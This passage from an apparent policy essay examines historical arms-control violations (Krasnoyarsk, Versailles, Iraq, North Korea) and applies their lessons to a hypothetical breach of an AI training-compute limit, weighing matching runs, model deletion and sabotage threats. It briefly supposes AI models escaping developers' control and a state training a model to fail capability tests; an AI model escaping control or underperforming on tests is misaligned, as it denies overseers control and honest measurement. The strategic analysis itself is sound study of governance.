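The reasons behind the forecast also weakened Weinberger's case for the package. If thousands of extra Soviet warheads would have changed little because both sides already had so many, 100 extra American ones could hardly have done Moscow serious harm. And if the Soviets chose their forces with little regard to American restraint, ending that restraint would not have given them much reason to comply. Reagan's decision did concern them enough that they asked for a special meeting of the SALT compliance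 commission in July 1986 to discuss it, according to the White House's *National Security Decision Directive 260*. But Weinberger had expected the Poseidons to provide real leverage only through their possible use in SDI, and by then Reagan had ordered the navy to scrap them.

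## What responses did to the violators' behaviour

Almost nine months after Reagan gave up the SALT II limits, his administration could not name any Soviet violation that the decision had corrected. A White House directive of February 1987 stated that "no corrective action has been taken" on the large radar near Krasnoyarsk and that Soviet encryption still hindered American monitoring. Yet in September 1989 the Soviet Union agreed to tear down the radar and asked for nothing in return. Few violators have returned to compliance peacefully, so it matters how far American pressure caused the Soviet Union to do so.

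### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

American intelligence discovered the radar in July 1983, probably a year or more after construction began. The larger of its two buildings was eventually more than 80 metres high and 150 metres long. The radar was over 700 kilometres from the nearest border and faced northeast across Siberia, so it broke the ABM Treaty's rule on early-warning radars. The Soviet Union said the radar would track satellites, a use the treaty did not restrict. But a satellite-tracking radar has to point upward, and this one faced the horizon. Even critics of Reagan's compliance policy found the explanation unconvincing.

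Moscow's aim is less clear. Former Soviet officials have said they needed to close a gap in their early-warning network and first considered Norilsk, in the far north, where a radar would have been legal. Building on permafrost would have been difficult and expensive, so they chose Krasnoyarsk. According to the National Institute for Public Policy, they expected the United States to find the radar quickly but to treat it as a technical violation. If the officials were telling the truth, the main gain was saving money. Pentagon officials believed instead that the site was ideal for directing interceptors against incoming warheads, which would have made the radar the centre of a national missile defence.

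The dispute over the radar's military significance was never settled. The CIA concluded in 1986 that its main job was to detect and track missiles, but the published part of the agency's report did not address whether it could also direct interceptors. Members of Congress who visited the site in 1987 thought it poorly suited to that task, and argued that an unfinished radar did not yet violate the treaty. The administration worried about timing, because a large radar took five to seven years to build, while the Soviets could stockpile interceptors and small radars in secret. NATO allies agreed that the radar was illegal but were not impressed by the talk of a national defence.

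The United States never designed a military response specifically for Krasnoyarsk. Its response was corrective, in that it demanded that the Soviets dismantle the radar and linked new agreements to that demand. It applied the link inconsistently. The February 1987 directive called compliance "an essential prerequisite for further arms control agreements", but in December Reagan signed the INF Treaty with the radar still standing. In August 1988 his negotiators said the radar made it impossible to conclude either START or a planned agreement on missile defence and space weapons. The Pentagon also wanted Reagan to declare a material breach, which would have entitled the United States to suspend or end the ABM Treaty, but the State Department objected and he never did.

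### What Moscow offered instead

The two governments first argued about the radar in the Standing Consultative Commission, which handled disputes under the ABM Treaty. Weinberger, quoted by Roberts, once called the commission "a diplomatic carpet under which Soviet violations have been continuously swept". Its delegates could only repeat official positions, and ministers and presidents did the serious bargaining.

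In October 1985 the Soviets suggested that they would stop building the Krasnoyarsk radar if the United States stopped work on its radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England. The Americans answered that they were only modernising sites that predated the ABM Treaty. A Soviet memorandum of November 1987, whose signatories included Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze and the heads of the defence ministry and the KGB, set out further fallback positions. As a last resort, Moscow would remove the Krasnoyarsk radar's equipment if both sides promised not to withdraw from the treaty for ten years. That promise would have kept the United States from deploying the defences that SDI was meant to produce.

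Reagan told Gorbachev in May 1988 that he could not agree to such a promise until the Soviet Union had corrected its violations. That September Gorbachev proposed turning the site into an international centre for peaceful space research. The United States refused this too, because the buildings would have remained.

A year later Gorbachev wrote to President George H. W. Bush that the Soviet Union would dismantle the radar without conditions. In October 1989 Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the radar was a "clear violation", and claimed that the political leadership had needed four years to find out the truth. The National Institute for Public Policy disputes this claim because the Politburo had reportedly approved the site and Shevardnadze had signed the 1987 memorandum.

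The demolition was slow. It had not begun by February 1990, when the Bush administration privately decided to sign START if the Soviets accepted its terms for eliminating the radar and made reasonable progress. The presidents signed the treaty in July 1991. The following April, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, the United States agreed in principle to let Russia convert what was left into a furniture factory. By February 1993 the receiver building was down from 19 storeys to five, and satellite images from 2017 show that nothing remains.

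### American pressure and change in Moscow

The National Institute for Public Policy attributes the Soviet decision to give up the radar mainly to the United States holding to its demand year after year, and secondarily to Gorbachev's rise to power. Neither cause explains the timing by itself. The United States made the same demand of Gorbachev's predecessors, Yuri Andropov and Konstantin Chernenko, without success, and Gorbachev defended the radar for four and a half years before giving it up.

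Gorbachev had his own reasons to concede. He wanted better relations with the West, lower military spending and more control over his generals, and an unfinished radar that was blocking START furthered none of these aims. A Soviet leader who cared less about START would have lost little from the American refusal to sign it. By early 1990 the Soviets had also destroyed a smaller missile-defence radar at Gomel, which the United States had declared illegal in 1987 but had protested about much less. This suggests that Moscow's attitude to the ABM Treaty as a whole had changed.

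The change in Moscow therefore probably made the concession possible, while American pressure determined its terms. If Reagan had accepted one of the earlier offers, Gorbachev would have obtained a halt to two Western radars or a ten-year restriction on SDI in exchange for ending a violation. Other states would have learned that they could trade an illegal radar for concessions.

Roberts found few examples of restored compliance except where the regime had changed, and he named Russia as a regime that had. Krasnoyarsk is a partial exception, because the Communist Party was still in power when Gorbachev gave in. Although the United States had imposed no separate penalty, the Soviet Union ended up worse off than if it had complied, because it had paid for an enormous radar that never went into operation.

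### Germany, Iraq and North Korea

Krasnoyarsk is the only success among the four cases in the National Institute for Public Policy's 2018 study. The study selected historical cases that involved undisputed violations and lasted long enough to show how violators and enforcers reacted to each other.

| Violation | What the violator gained | Main responses | Apparent purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
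| Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, found in 1983 | Cheaper early warning, and perhaps the start of a national missile defence | Diplomatic pressure and refusal to conclude some new treaties | Correction | The Soviets dismantled the radar |
| German breaches of the Versailles Treaty, 1919–1935 | A base for rapid rearmament | Threats of occupation, then concessions | Correction, then accommodation | Partial compliance, then open rearmament |
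| Iraqi concealment and obstruction, 1991–2003 | Knowledge and equipment for rebuilding its weapons later | Sanctions, air strikes and invasion | Correction, then punishment and removal of the government | Iraq destroyed most of its weapons, partly in secret, and lost a war |
| North Korean nuclear programme, 1992–2009 | Nuclear weapons | Aid, sanctions and negotiation | Correction | A temporary freeze, then nuclear tests |

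The Versailles Treaty limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned tanks, submarines and military aircraft. German firms designed tanks they called "tractors", and almost 1,000 German pilots, mechanics and engineers trained at a secret base in the Soviet Union. Germany met most of Britain and France's demands after they jointly threatened occupation in 1920, and it accepted another ultimatum in 1921. Actual occupation worked less well. When France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr in 1923 over unpaid reparations, Germany stopped almost all arms inspections for the year.

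The Allies then lost interest. They left the northern Rhineland in early 1926 and ended the inspections a year later, although their own inspectors had reported a long list of unresolved violations. According to the study, no German violation of the 1920s had a dramatic military effect alone, but together they prepared the rearmament of the 1930s. A government that offset each violation in proportion to its separate military effect would have done almost nothing. Hitler renounced the limits in March 1935, and in June Britain signed an agreement that allowed Germany a navy 35% as large as Britain's, including submarines, which legalised what Germany had been building illegally.

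After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles under inspection, and kept sanctions in place in the meantime. Iraq's imports fell from $7.6 billion in 1990 to about $1 billion a year. Inspectors destroyed more than 38,000 chemical munitions. Iraq secretly destroyed most of its undeclared weapons itself, but it hid documents, lied about its biological and nuclear work and could not prove what it had destroyed. The pressure had removed most of the weapons, but inspections and sanctions continued because Iraq had not given a credible account of its programmes.

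Saddam Hussein complained on tape in August 1991 that the inspectors "didn't give you anything in exchange, not even a piece of bread." Hans Blix, who later led the UN inspections, thought that Iraq had made concessions on inspections when it saw a chance of ending the sanctions. But Roberts reports that American leaders hinted that the sanctions would last until Saddam fell, even if inspectors found Iraq free of banned weapons. These hints took away much of Iraq's reason to comply and turned the sanctions from a corrective measure into a punishment.

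Military force had mixed effects. The United States and Britain bombed Iraq for 70 hours in December 1998, and the inspectors, who had just left, did not return for four years. The National Institute for Public Policy judges the bombing counterproductive. In November 2002, facing the threat of invasion, Iraq let the inspectors back in and soon produced a declaration of about 12,000 pages, but it was still invaded over weapons it no longer had.

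North Korea told inspectors in 1992 that it had produced 90 grams of plutonium. The inspectors found discrepancies and asked to see two undeclared sites, but North Korea refused. Under the Agreed Framework of 1994, it froze its plutonium reactors for eight years, while the United States, Japan and South Korea spent about $2.4 billion on fuel oil and two reactors that were never completed. The freeze was a real, if temporary, correction. But North Korea was secretly working on uranium enrichment, the other route to a bomb, and when its partners suspended the oil in 2002, it expelled the inspectors and left the NPT.

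A small financial penalty had a surprisingly large effect on North Korea. In September 2005 the US Treasury acted against a bank in Macau, which froze about $25 million in North Korean funds. North Korea refused to carry out a new disarmament agreement until it got the money back. It tested its first nuclear device in October 2006, and the United States agreed to return the funds in March 2007. The money brought North Korea back to the negotiations, but it kept its weapons and tested another device in May 2009.

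### What the study concluded about penalties

The National Institute for Public Policy concluded that differences in stakes and resolve between violators and enforcers may matter most. Germany wanted to be a great power again, and Saddam Hussein and North Korea's Kim Jong Il thought their survival was at stake, while the governments enforcing the rules had many other concerns. The institute also concluded that the threat of military action may be the most effective way to influence an authoritarian government, or one that accepted an agreement under duress.

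The evidence for this second conclusion is uneven. German concessions closely followed threats of occupation, but they were partial and lasted only as long as the threats did. The study suggests that these threats may also have fed German resentment of the treaty. In 1994, the Clinton administration considered military options against North Korea and judged all of them too dangerous. Roberts reports that the American negotiator, Robert Gallucci, said sanctions were instrumental in North Korea's decisions during that crisis. But the United States had little allied support for new sanctions, and the agreement also offered North Korea a great deal.

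### How violators resisted

Partial compliance was a common tactic. The CIA described Iraq's version as "cheat and retreat". Iraq hid something, and when inspectors found it, Iraq gave up that item and usually little else. Each concession gave tired enforcers a reason to stop. Germany also appointed a liaison committee, supposedly to help the Allied inspectors, but the committee usually gave away their surprise visits in advance. Iraq set up a similar organisation in the 1990s.

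Violators also tried to divide the enforcers. German officials played down the violations and complained that the treaty was unfair, which persuaded the British but not the French. Iraq gave French, Russian and Chinese officials vouchers for oil that they could resell at a profit, and bribed inspectors to reveal their plans. It also owed Russia between $7 billion and $9 billion, which Russia could hardly collect while sanctions lasted. By 2000 Iraq's imports had reached $13.7 billion, well above their level before sanctions. The National Institute for Public Policy treats this as a sign of corruption, though the Security Council had approved larger oil sales to pay for food and medicine.

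North Korea made enforcement frightening by threatening several times in 1994 to answer new sanctions with military force. South Korea and Japan, which were within its reach, may have believed the threats. Hitler achieved something similar by bluffing when he sent troops into the demilitarised Rhineland in March 1936. France overestimated German strength and would not act without Britain. Historians agree that a military response would have succeeded quickly.

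Tactics such as bribing foreign officials work against penalties and corrective pressure because both depend on governments that can change their minds. They work less well against offsets. Iraq could pay a foreign official to argue against sanctions, but bribing officials in Paris would not have made an American missile defence in the Gulf less effective.

### States that the violation does not threaten

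Roberts argued in 2001 that cheating that does not endanger a treaty's other members may not produce a coalition willing to enforce the treaty. He based this on the regional indifference to Iraq and North Korea described earlier and did not count cases systematically. The problem had mattered less during the Cold War, because the most important agreements had only two members and a Soviet violation threatened the one that had to respond.

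The Security Council's handling of Iraq shows how support for enforcement can weaken. Its members at first agreed unanimously that Iraq's banned weapons had to be eliminated. Some of the permanent members then became eager to trade for Iraqi oil, China was uneasy about interfering in another state's affairs, and several governments came to see American power as the larger danger. In December 1999 China, France, Russia and Malaysia abstained when the Council created a new inspection commission. India and Pakistan, which had not violated the NPT because they had never joined it, conducted nuclear tests in 1998. The Council's five permanent members agreed that both countries should show restraint, but the United States found almost no support for economic penalties.

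A lack of partners weakens an embargo much more than it weakens an offset. Suppose that A buys 30% of B's exports and bans them all. If every other state does the same, B loses all its export income. If no other state joins, B may sell the goods elsewhere at, say, a 10% discount and lose only 3% of that income. If A instead offsets B's illegal missiles by moving its own missiles to submarines, the submarines are equally useful whether or not other states care about the violation. A also has its own reason to pay for the offset, since it is the state under threat.

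There are exceptions on both sides. Missiles based on an ally's territory need the ally's consent, and a state can impose some penalties alone, such as a larger arms build-up or the refusal of something that only it can provide. The American refusal to sign START was corrective rather than punitive, but it also withheld something that only the United States could provide, its own signature. The National Institute for Public Policy doubts that the NATO allies, had they been parties to the ABM Treaty, would have insisted for more than six years that the Krasnoyarsk radar be dismantled.

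Roberts warned that unilateral American strikes against illegal weapons would anger other governments and make it harder to form coalitions against later violators.

### What so few cases can show

The authors selected only undisputed violations, so deterrence had already failed in every case they studied. They acknowledge that this may skew the sample, but reply that few arms control agreements have escaped violation altogether. That doesn't remove the problem, because an agreement that was violated once may have prevented several other violations. Suppose that 20 governments consider cheating and the threat of a penalty deters 15 of them. The other five will be those that want the weapon most or doubt the threat most. A historian who studied only those five would conclude that penalties are useless, although they had worked in three cases out of four. The 15 deterred governments would be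 hard to study, because they would have had little reason to record why they decided against cheating.

It is also hard to separate the causes within each case. In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the head of Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq quickly admitted that it had produced biological weapons and had planned a crash programme to build a nuclear bomb. The defection prompted these admissions, but Iraq might not have confessed if it had not still hoped to escape the sanctions. Causes are even harder to separate when governments give one measure several purposes, as the United States did in 1985–86. It did so again when Russia violated the INF Treaty with its 9M729 cruise missile, responding with plans for a sea-launched missile meant both to strengthen its own forces and to push Moscow back into compliance.

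The enforcers in the four cases mostly demanded correction and seldom tried simply to cancel the violator's gain. The cases therefore provide very little evidence about offsetting, and cannot show whether it would have changed a violator's behaviour more or less than a penalty did. Victors imposed two of the agreements after a war, and a defeated state has less reason to preserve such terms than a treaty it negotiated. Krasnoyarsk differed from the other cases in several ways: the treaty had only two members, they were roughly equal in power, the United States never dropped its demand, and the violator gained a leader who wanted better relations. Because Krasnoyarsk was the only success, it is impossible to tell which of these differences led to it.

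## Offsetting a training run that exceeds an agreed AI limit

Suppose that A and B, the two states in the missile example, agree not to train any AI model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and that B secretly trains one with 4 × 10<sup>26</sup>. These figures are illustrative, and a real limit would probably be higher, because Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the largest known training run, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

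### What the violator gains

B now has a stronger model than the agreement allows. The model's military value depends mostly on how much better it is than A's models. If both states had models that were equally good at finding software flaws, each could use its models to repair its own systems, but a state with a much better model could find flaws that its rival had missed.

B has also gained time, since A will need months to build an equally strong model. Experts disagree about how much a state could do with such a lead. In the RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr expects very advanced AI to arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields. He thinks many of its benefits will take years to appear, because scientists must validate discoveries and factories must make new products. If he is right, B's lead could end before B had fielded any new weapons.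 Software is an exception, because B could use a model that breaks into computer networks almost as soon as B had tested it.

B may also be able to speed up its AI research by handing part of the work to the new model. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, use the term "intelligence recursion" for AI research done entirely by AI systems. They consider it the most plausible way for one state to pull far ahead of the others. Even a modest speed-up would complicate an offset. Suppose that the new model doubles the pace of B's research and that A needs eight months to train an equally good one. In that time A does eight months' worth of research and B does 16. A's new model then matches the one B trained illegally, but B has done eight more months' worth of research and may already have a better model.

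A's estimate of the gain will probably determine how strongly it responds. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith 2025) reported on RAND exercises about how the US government should react to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. Participants who thought that AGI would favour its first builder recommended a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures.

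### Estimating the gain under a compute limit

B used four times the permitted computation. A can express this excess in time by comparing it with the normal growth of training runs. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the computation used to train the most advanced language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020. At that rate, a fourfold increase takes

12 × ln 4 / ln 5 ≈ 10.3 months.

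Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of four to six times a year, which gives a range of 9 to 12 months. B has therefore gone about as far past the limit as unrestricted developers would go in ten months. For comparison, Wildeford and Delaney wrote in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (April 2025) that China was only about six months behind the United States in AI.

The ten months measure the size of the excess, not how long B will stay ahead. If A keeps to the limit, its largest runs remain at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and it can catch up only by improving its training methods. If A responds, B's lead lasts until the response takes effect.

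The conversion could also change within a year or two. Developers have increased computation partly by training for longer, and Epoch AI found that their runs have lengthened by about 1.4 times a year. It also estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, and developers may reach that length around 2027. If they then stop lengthening their runs and do not add chips any faster, growth in computation would fall from 5 to about 3.6 times a year. The same fourfold excess would then equal 13 months of growth.

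The effect of the extra computation on the capability of B's model is harder to estimate. The best score on Epoch AI's general index of AI capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Ten months at that pace would add about 12 points. But scores have risen partly because developers found better training methods, so 12 points probably overstates what B gained from computation alone.

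A will also be uncertain about how much computation B used. Suppose A's intelligence agencies can say only that B used 80,000 to 120,000 chips at 30% to 50% of their full speed of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, for 100 to 130 days. The low figures give 2.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and the high ones 6.7 × 10<sup>26</sup>, so the excess could equal anything from 5 to 14 months of growth. A can narrow this range by learning more about the building, its electricity supply or the dates of the run. Even the lowest estimate puts B over the limit.

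### Estimating the gain under a capability limit

Now suppose the agreement bans any model that can complete more than 20% of 100 simulated break-ins to computer networks, and B's model completes 50%. With so few tasks, chance alone could move the score by about ten points in either direction. The tools and time the testers allow could move it further.

Even an exact score would not measure B's gain. In the missile example, A's planners could calculate that 20 extra missiles would destroy about five more of A's own. They have no similar way to calculate how many more of A's real networks B can enter with a model that scored 30 points above the limit. The simulated networks may be much easier to enter than the real ones, or A may already have repaired the flaws that the model is good at finding. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an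 AI Race*, observe that AI "escapes easy counting" and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise and often fail to measure what they are meant to. They therefore expect rival states to reach different conclusions about the balance of power.

A may not be able to run the test, because B controls the model and could refuse access or train it to fail. A would then have to rely on espionage. David Abecassis explained why this is difficult in *Refining MAIM*, an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that presents his own views. He pointed out that developers cannot reliably predict how good their next model will be at a task such as finding software flaws. They can also produce a forbidden ability without aiming for it, since a model built for ordinary programming will probably also be better at AI research. Developers can also make a finished model considerably more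 capable with further training and better tools, so a test that B passed in March may no longer be valid in September.

Under a capability limit, A also has no clear stopping point. Under the compute limit, A has matched B when its run reaches 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. But if A aims for a score of 50%, it doesn't know how much computation that will take and might produce a model that scores 70%. B would then have a reason to train another model. Exaggerated missile counts can cause similar escalation, but satellite observations can eventually correct them.

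### The matching run

The most direct offset is a *matching run*, in which A trains its own model with 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. This takes about 116 days on 100,000 chips that each run at 40% of a peak speed of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second.

A must first discover the breach and decide how to respond. Suppose A finds out 90 days after B finishes its model and takes another 30 days to decide. A's model is then ready 236 days after B's, so B leads for about eight months. This estimate leaves out the extra months that both sides may need to refine and test their models.

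The table shows how B's lead changes with the number of A's chips and the speed of detection, assuming that B also used 100,000 chips and needed 116 days.

| Situation | A's training time | B's lead |
|---|---|---|
| A detects the breach 90 days after B finishes and decides in 30 | 116 days | 236 days |
| The same, but A uses 500,000 chips | 23 days | 143 days |
| A detects the run 90 days after it starts and decides in 30 | 116 days | 120 days |
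| A detects the run 10 days after it starts and decides in 5 | 116 days | 15 days |
| As in the first row, but A must first spend 2.1 years building a data centre | 116 days | About 1,000 days |

Extra chips would shorten B's lead, but even if A could train its model overnight, B would still lead for the 120 days that A spent detecting the breach and deciding what to do. Detecting the run while it is under way helps more, because B can't use its model until the run ends. Nitze's standard requires a response to deny the violator its benefit, so A would have to finish its own model before B could use the one it had trained.

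The last row gives the strongest reason for a hedge. The 2.1 years is Epoch AI's estimate of how long developers need to build a data centre with a capacity of about one gigawatt. This run requires a much smaller site, but even that would take many months to build. A large AI power may already have the chips. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 performs about as many operations as each of the 100,000 chips in the example, so the run would need about a fifteenth of the site. But a private company owns Colossus 2, so a government would need a contract or a law that let it take over that share at short notice. It would also need data and tested software ready for a run larger than any it had been allowed to carry out.

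A government that can start such a run within days can also use its preparations to cheat, as it could with stored warheads. The matching run would itself exceed the limit, so A would need a legal right to carry it out. The agreement could include a clause like the 1936 escalator clause, but let A exceed the limit only as far as B had. As with battleships, the limit might then rise for everyone, perhaps to 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP within a year of the first breach.

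Even if A used as much computation as B, its model might be less capable. If B's training methods were twice as efficient as A's, A would need 8 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to reach the same ability, which would take 231 days on 100,000 chips. A would then have used eight times the limit in response to a run that used four times the limit, and B could accuse it of retaliating disproportionately.

### Limits that protect a balance and limits that guard against a shared danger

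A matching run makes sense if A and B set the limit to stay level. Once both have a model trained with 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, neither has a clear lead, except for whatever B gained while it was ahead.

But states may also agree on a limit because they are afraid of the models themselves. A model that escaped its developers' control could harm both countries, whichever had trained it. If A responds to B's dangerous model by training another, two models could escape. If each has an independent 5% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95<sup>2</sup>, or almost 10%. The second model would add less risk if both were likely to fail for the same reasons. A's model could also be the more dangerous of the two, because A would be training in a hurry and might shorten its safety tests.

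Rendall and colleagues distinguish three dangers in an AI race: a rival may overtake, the race may lead to war, and people may lose control of AI. Matching reduces the danger that B will stay ahead of A but increases the danger that people will lose control of AI. It could raise or lower the risk of war. A is less likely to attack out of fear once it has caught up, but B may see the matching run as the start of an attempt to overtake it.

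Governments can decide which kind of limit they have by asking whether they would be content if both sides exceeded it by the same amount. Two states with 120 missiles each are about as safe as they were with 100, but if each trains a model it may not be able to control, both are less safe than before.

Many AI limits would probably serve both purposes, and the parties might disagree about which mattered more. If A signed mainly to stay level and B mainly out of fear of losing control of AI, A would consider its matching run a fair response, while B would consider it a second violation. Negotiators could make this dispute less likely by stating the limit's purpose in the agreement and specifying whether a breach entitles the other side to exceed it.

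Fear of a shared disaster may not be enough to prevent matching. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares a race to AGI with a nuclear standoff in a formal model. In the nuclear case, a state strikes first only if the value of winning exceeds

(*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*,

where *I* is the cost of making the attempt, *π* is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, and *D* is the damage from a nuclear war if it does not. With *I* = 10 and *π* = 0.5, doubling *D* from 100 to 200 raises the threshold from 120 to 220, so a more terrible war makes a first strike less attractive. In the AI race, the damage from a catastrophe has no effect on the threshold, because a player who waits does not make the catastrophe any less likely.

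That assumption is probably too strong for a matching run. In the 5% example, A would halve the total risk by not training a second model. But A would then remain behind B, and B would share the benefit of the lower risk, so A might still decide to match.

### Offsets that do not need a second model

If the limit guards against a shared danger, A needs a way to cancel B's advantage without creating another dangerous model. The simplest way is for B to delete the model it trained. Deletion is a correction, since only B can do it, but it also removes most of the advantage A would otherwise have to offset, and B could do it in a day.

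It is hard to verify that B has deleted a trained model. The model is a file of numbers, and a trillion numbers stored at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Inspectors can watch B cut up 20 missiles, but they cannot be sure that no copy of a file remains. They could instead monitor B's large data centres, because B would need many chips to run the model on a large scale. However, B could still run a few copies in secret without many chips.

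B could also seal the model. The two states could encrypt the file and each keep part of the key, so that neither could run it alone. Sealing would preserve the model for joint safety research or for later use under a higher limit. Hidden copies would undermine sealing as much as deletion. Neither measure would remove what B's engineers had learned, and B could already have used the model's answers to train a smaller one within the limit. Some of the gain may therefore be irreversible.

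Shared access would leave the model in use but end B's monopoly. B could give A a copy or let A's researchers use the model over a secure connection. This might take days, while a matching run would take almost four months, and it would leave only one model to test for dangerous behaviour. A copy is the better offset, because B could slow or cut off a connection in a crisis. But with a copy, a second government could also modify the model or lose control of it. Both governments would then benefit from the violation and might not be eager to restore the limit.

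A state might also steal a copy of the model. Wildeford and Delaney thought China could very probably steal an American model if it wanted to, given AI companies' security in 2025. Theft would narrow the gap without a training run, but a response that depends on espionage is difficult to write into a treaty, and it would favor the side with better spies.

A could improve its defences without B's consent. It could strengthen the security of its power grid, banks and military networks, and get better at detecting new diseases and producing vaccines. Like hardening missile silos, this would neither break the limit nor threaten B. A limit on training also does not restrict how much A uses the models it already has. A could have its permitted models search its own software for flaws, using the 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP that a matching run would require, although they might miss some flaws that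 B's stronger model could find.

RAND researchers have proposed broader strategies of this kind that do not assume an agreed limit. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend making the American AI industry harder to disrupt and developing ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces. They present this as an alternative to both winning the AI race and slowing it down. Mazarr centres his strategy on resilience, including infrastructure protection, disaster recovery and training for the population. He also wants the United States to keep investing in AI so that it does not fall decisively behind. Another RAND paper suggests that even a modest advantage in resilience could let a country that loses the sprint to advanced AI pull ahead later.

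Defences also help when nobody intends to attack. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 participants in which an AI-designed virus is accidentally released and causes a pandemic. Vaccines and disease monitoring would be just as valuable whether A, B or a private group had built the model used to design the virus.

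The main weakness of defences as an offset is that they take a long time to build. A cannot rebuild its power grid or hospitals during B's eight-month lead, so it would have to start years before any violation. Some fields may also favour the attacker. Rendall and colleagues cite fears that AI could help design new biological weapons or find the submarines that a nuclear deterrent depends on. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people. A's planners would have to decide which of these views to prepare for before seeing what B's model could do.

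### The threat to disable a rival's project

A could also try to stop B before it finishes the training run. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued that states can deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to disable the project. They called this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear strategy of mutual assured destruction. The threatened measures range from covert interference with training to physical attacks on data centres, and a state would begin with the milder ones. They also proposed that rivals discuss which projects are unacceptable and use inspections to show that nobody is pursuing them.

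The threat is not tied to a treaty violation, but it could serve as a response to one. If the limit guards against a shared danger, the threat would suit it better than matching, which would leave two dangerous models where the threat is meant to leave none. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, finds a similar advantage in deterrence generally, since mutual deterrence slows both sides down while racing speeds them up.

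Wildeford and Delaney complained that they could not tell whether Hendrycks and colleagues were predicting how states would behave or recommending how they should. A commenter defending the proposal below their article conceded that this could have been clearer and said the proposal was meant as both. The commenter argued that states already have the means and motive to disable threatening projects, and that they should keep their own projects vulnerable so that the threat remains credible.

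### Denial or punishment

Deterrence theorists distinguish denial, which persuades a state that its action will fail, from punishment, which persuades it that the action will do it more harm than good even if it succeeds. An attack that only stops B's training run is denial. In the terms used for treaty violations, it is an early offset, because it keeps B from gaining a forbidden model or a lead that would need offsetting. Hendrycks and Khoja also describe the proposal as preemption rather than retaliation, and therefore think it can deter B even if B cannot tell who attacked.

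Iklé's objection to offsets therefore applies here too. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND argued, as Hendrycks and Khoja quote them, that a state's loss from halting an AI project is "essentially the same" as its loss from sabotage. B ends up without a project whether it obeys A's threat or ignores it and A destroys the project, but ignoring the threat gives B a chance to succeed before A acts.

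The difference is the money B spent. Suppose the project costs $30 billion and B values dominance in AI at $1 trillion. If A's attack is the only risk, B expects to profit from trying unless A has more than a 97% chance of stopping it, which is a very high standard for sabotage. MIRI's essay concludes that attacks on AI projects would probably only delay them, because developers can restart from a saved version, repair damage and use other sites. A delay might be enough if A used the time to strengthen its defences, but it would give B little reason to stop.

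Abecassis therefore expected the threat to shift towards punishment. If sabotage cannot guarantee that the project fails, A has to threaten something B values more, such as its other industries or its armed forces. Hendrycks and colleagues include wider hostilities at the top of their range of responses. Such a threat might deter B, but it would make escalation much more likely, and A would lose the main advantage of denial, which is attacking only what it fears. The proposal is best described as moving from denial to punishment as the responses become more severe.

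Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat can be useful even against a state that refuses to give up. B would have to spend money protecting its project, which would leave less for research. A could also reserve its strongest threats for the riskiest methods, especially fully automated AI research, to push B towards safer ones. If B continued anyway, other states would know its intentions. These are reasonable arguments for an offset, since they describe making B slower and safer rather than deterring it. But a well-protected project is also harder to disable next time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if projects became highly resistant to sabotage, the threat would depend entirely on missile attacks, which they consider dangerously unstable.

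Timing is another difficulty. If A detects the 116-day run 90 days after it starts and takes 30 days to decide, it is ready to act on day 120, four days after B has finished. It would then have to find and destroy every copy of the trained model. A could act earlier only by deciding faster or accepting weaker evidence, and either would make an attack on an innocent project more likely. Mazarr fears that each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, and that the first to reach superintelligence could then prevent the other from attacking at all. He also doubts that either the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons.

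The threat may not be credible. Wildeford and Delaney noted that the American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China might prefer to risk American dominance in AI rather than launch one. They also argued that AI development has no moment as unmistakable as a missile launch. A state could approach superintelligence in steps so small that none seemed to justify an attack. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argued that states would find it harder to observe one another's progress than the proposal assumes.

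Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence does not need exact thresholds. The United States has never specified which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response, and its rivals have shown little interest in testing the threshold. They also expect automated AI research to take months or years to produce a superintelligence, which would leave time to react. In their view, many of the critics' complaints apply to any race for superintelligence, with or without their proposal. This last point is a fair answer to critics who blame the proposal for the rivalry, but it does not show that the threat would make a crisis safer.

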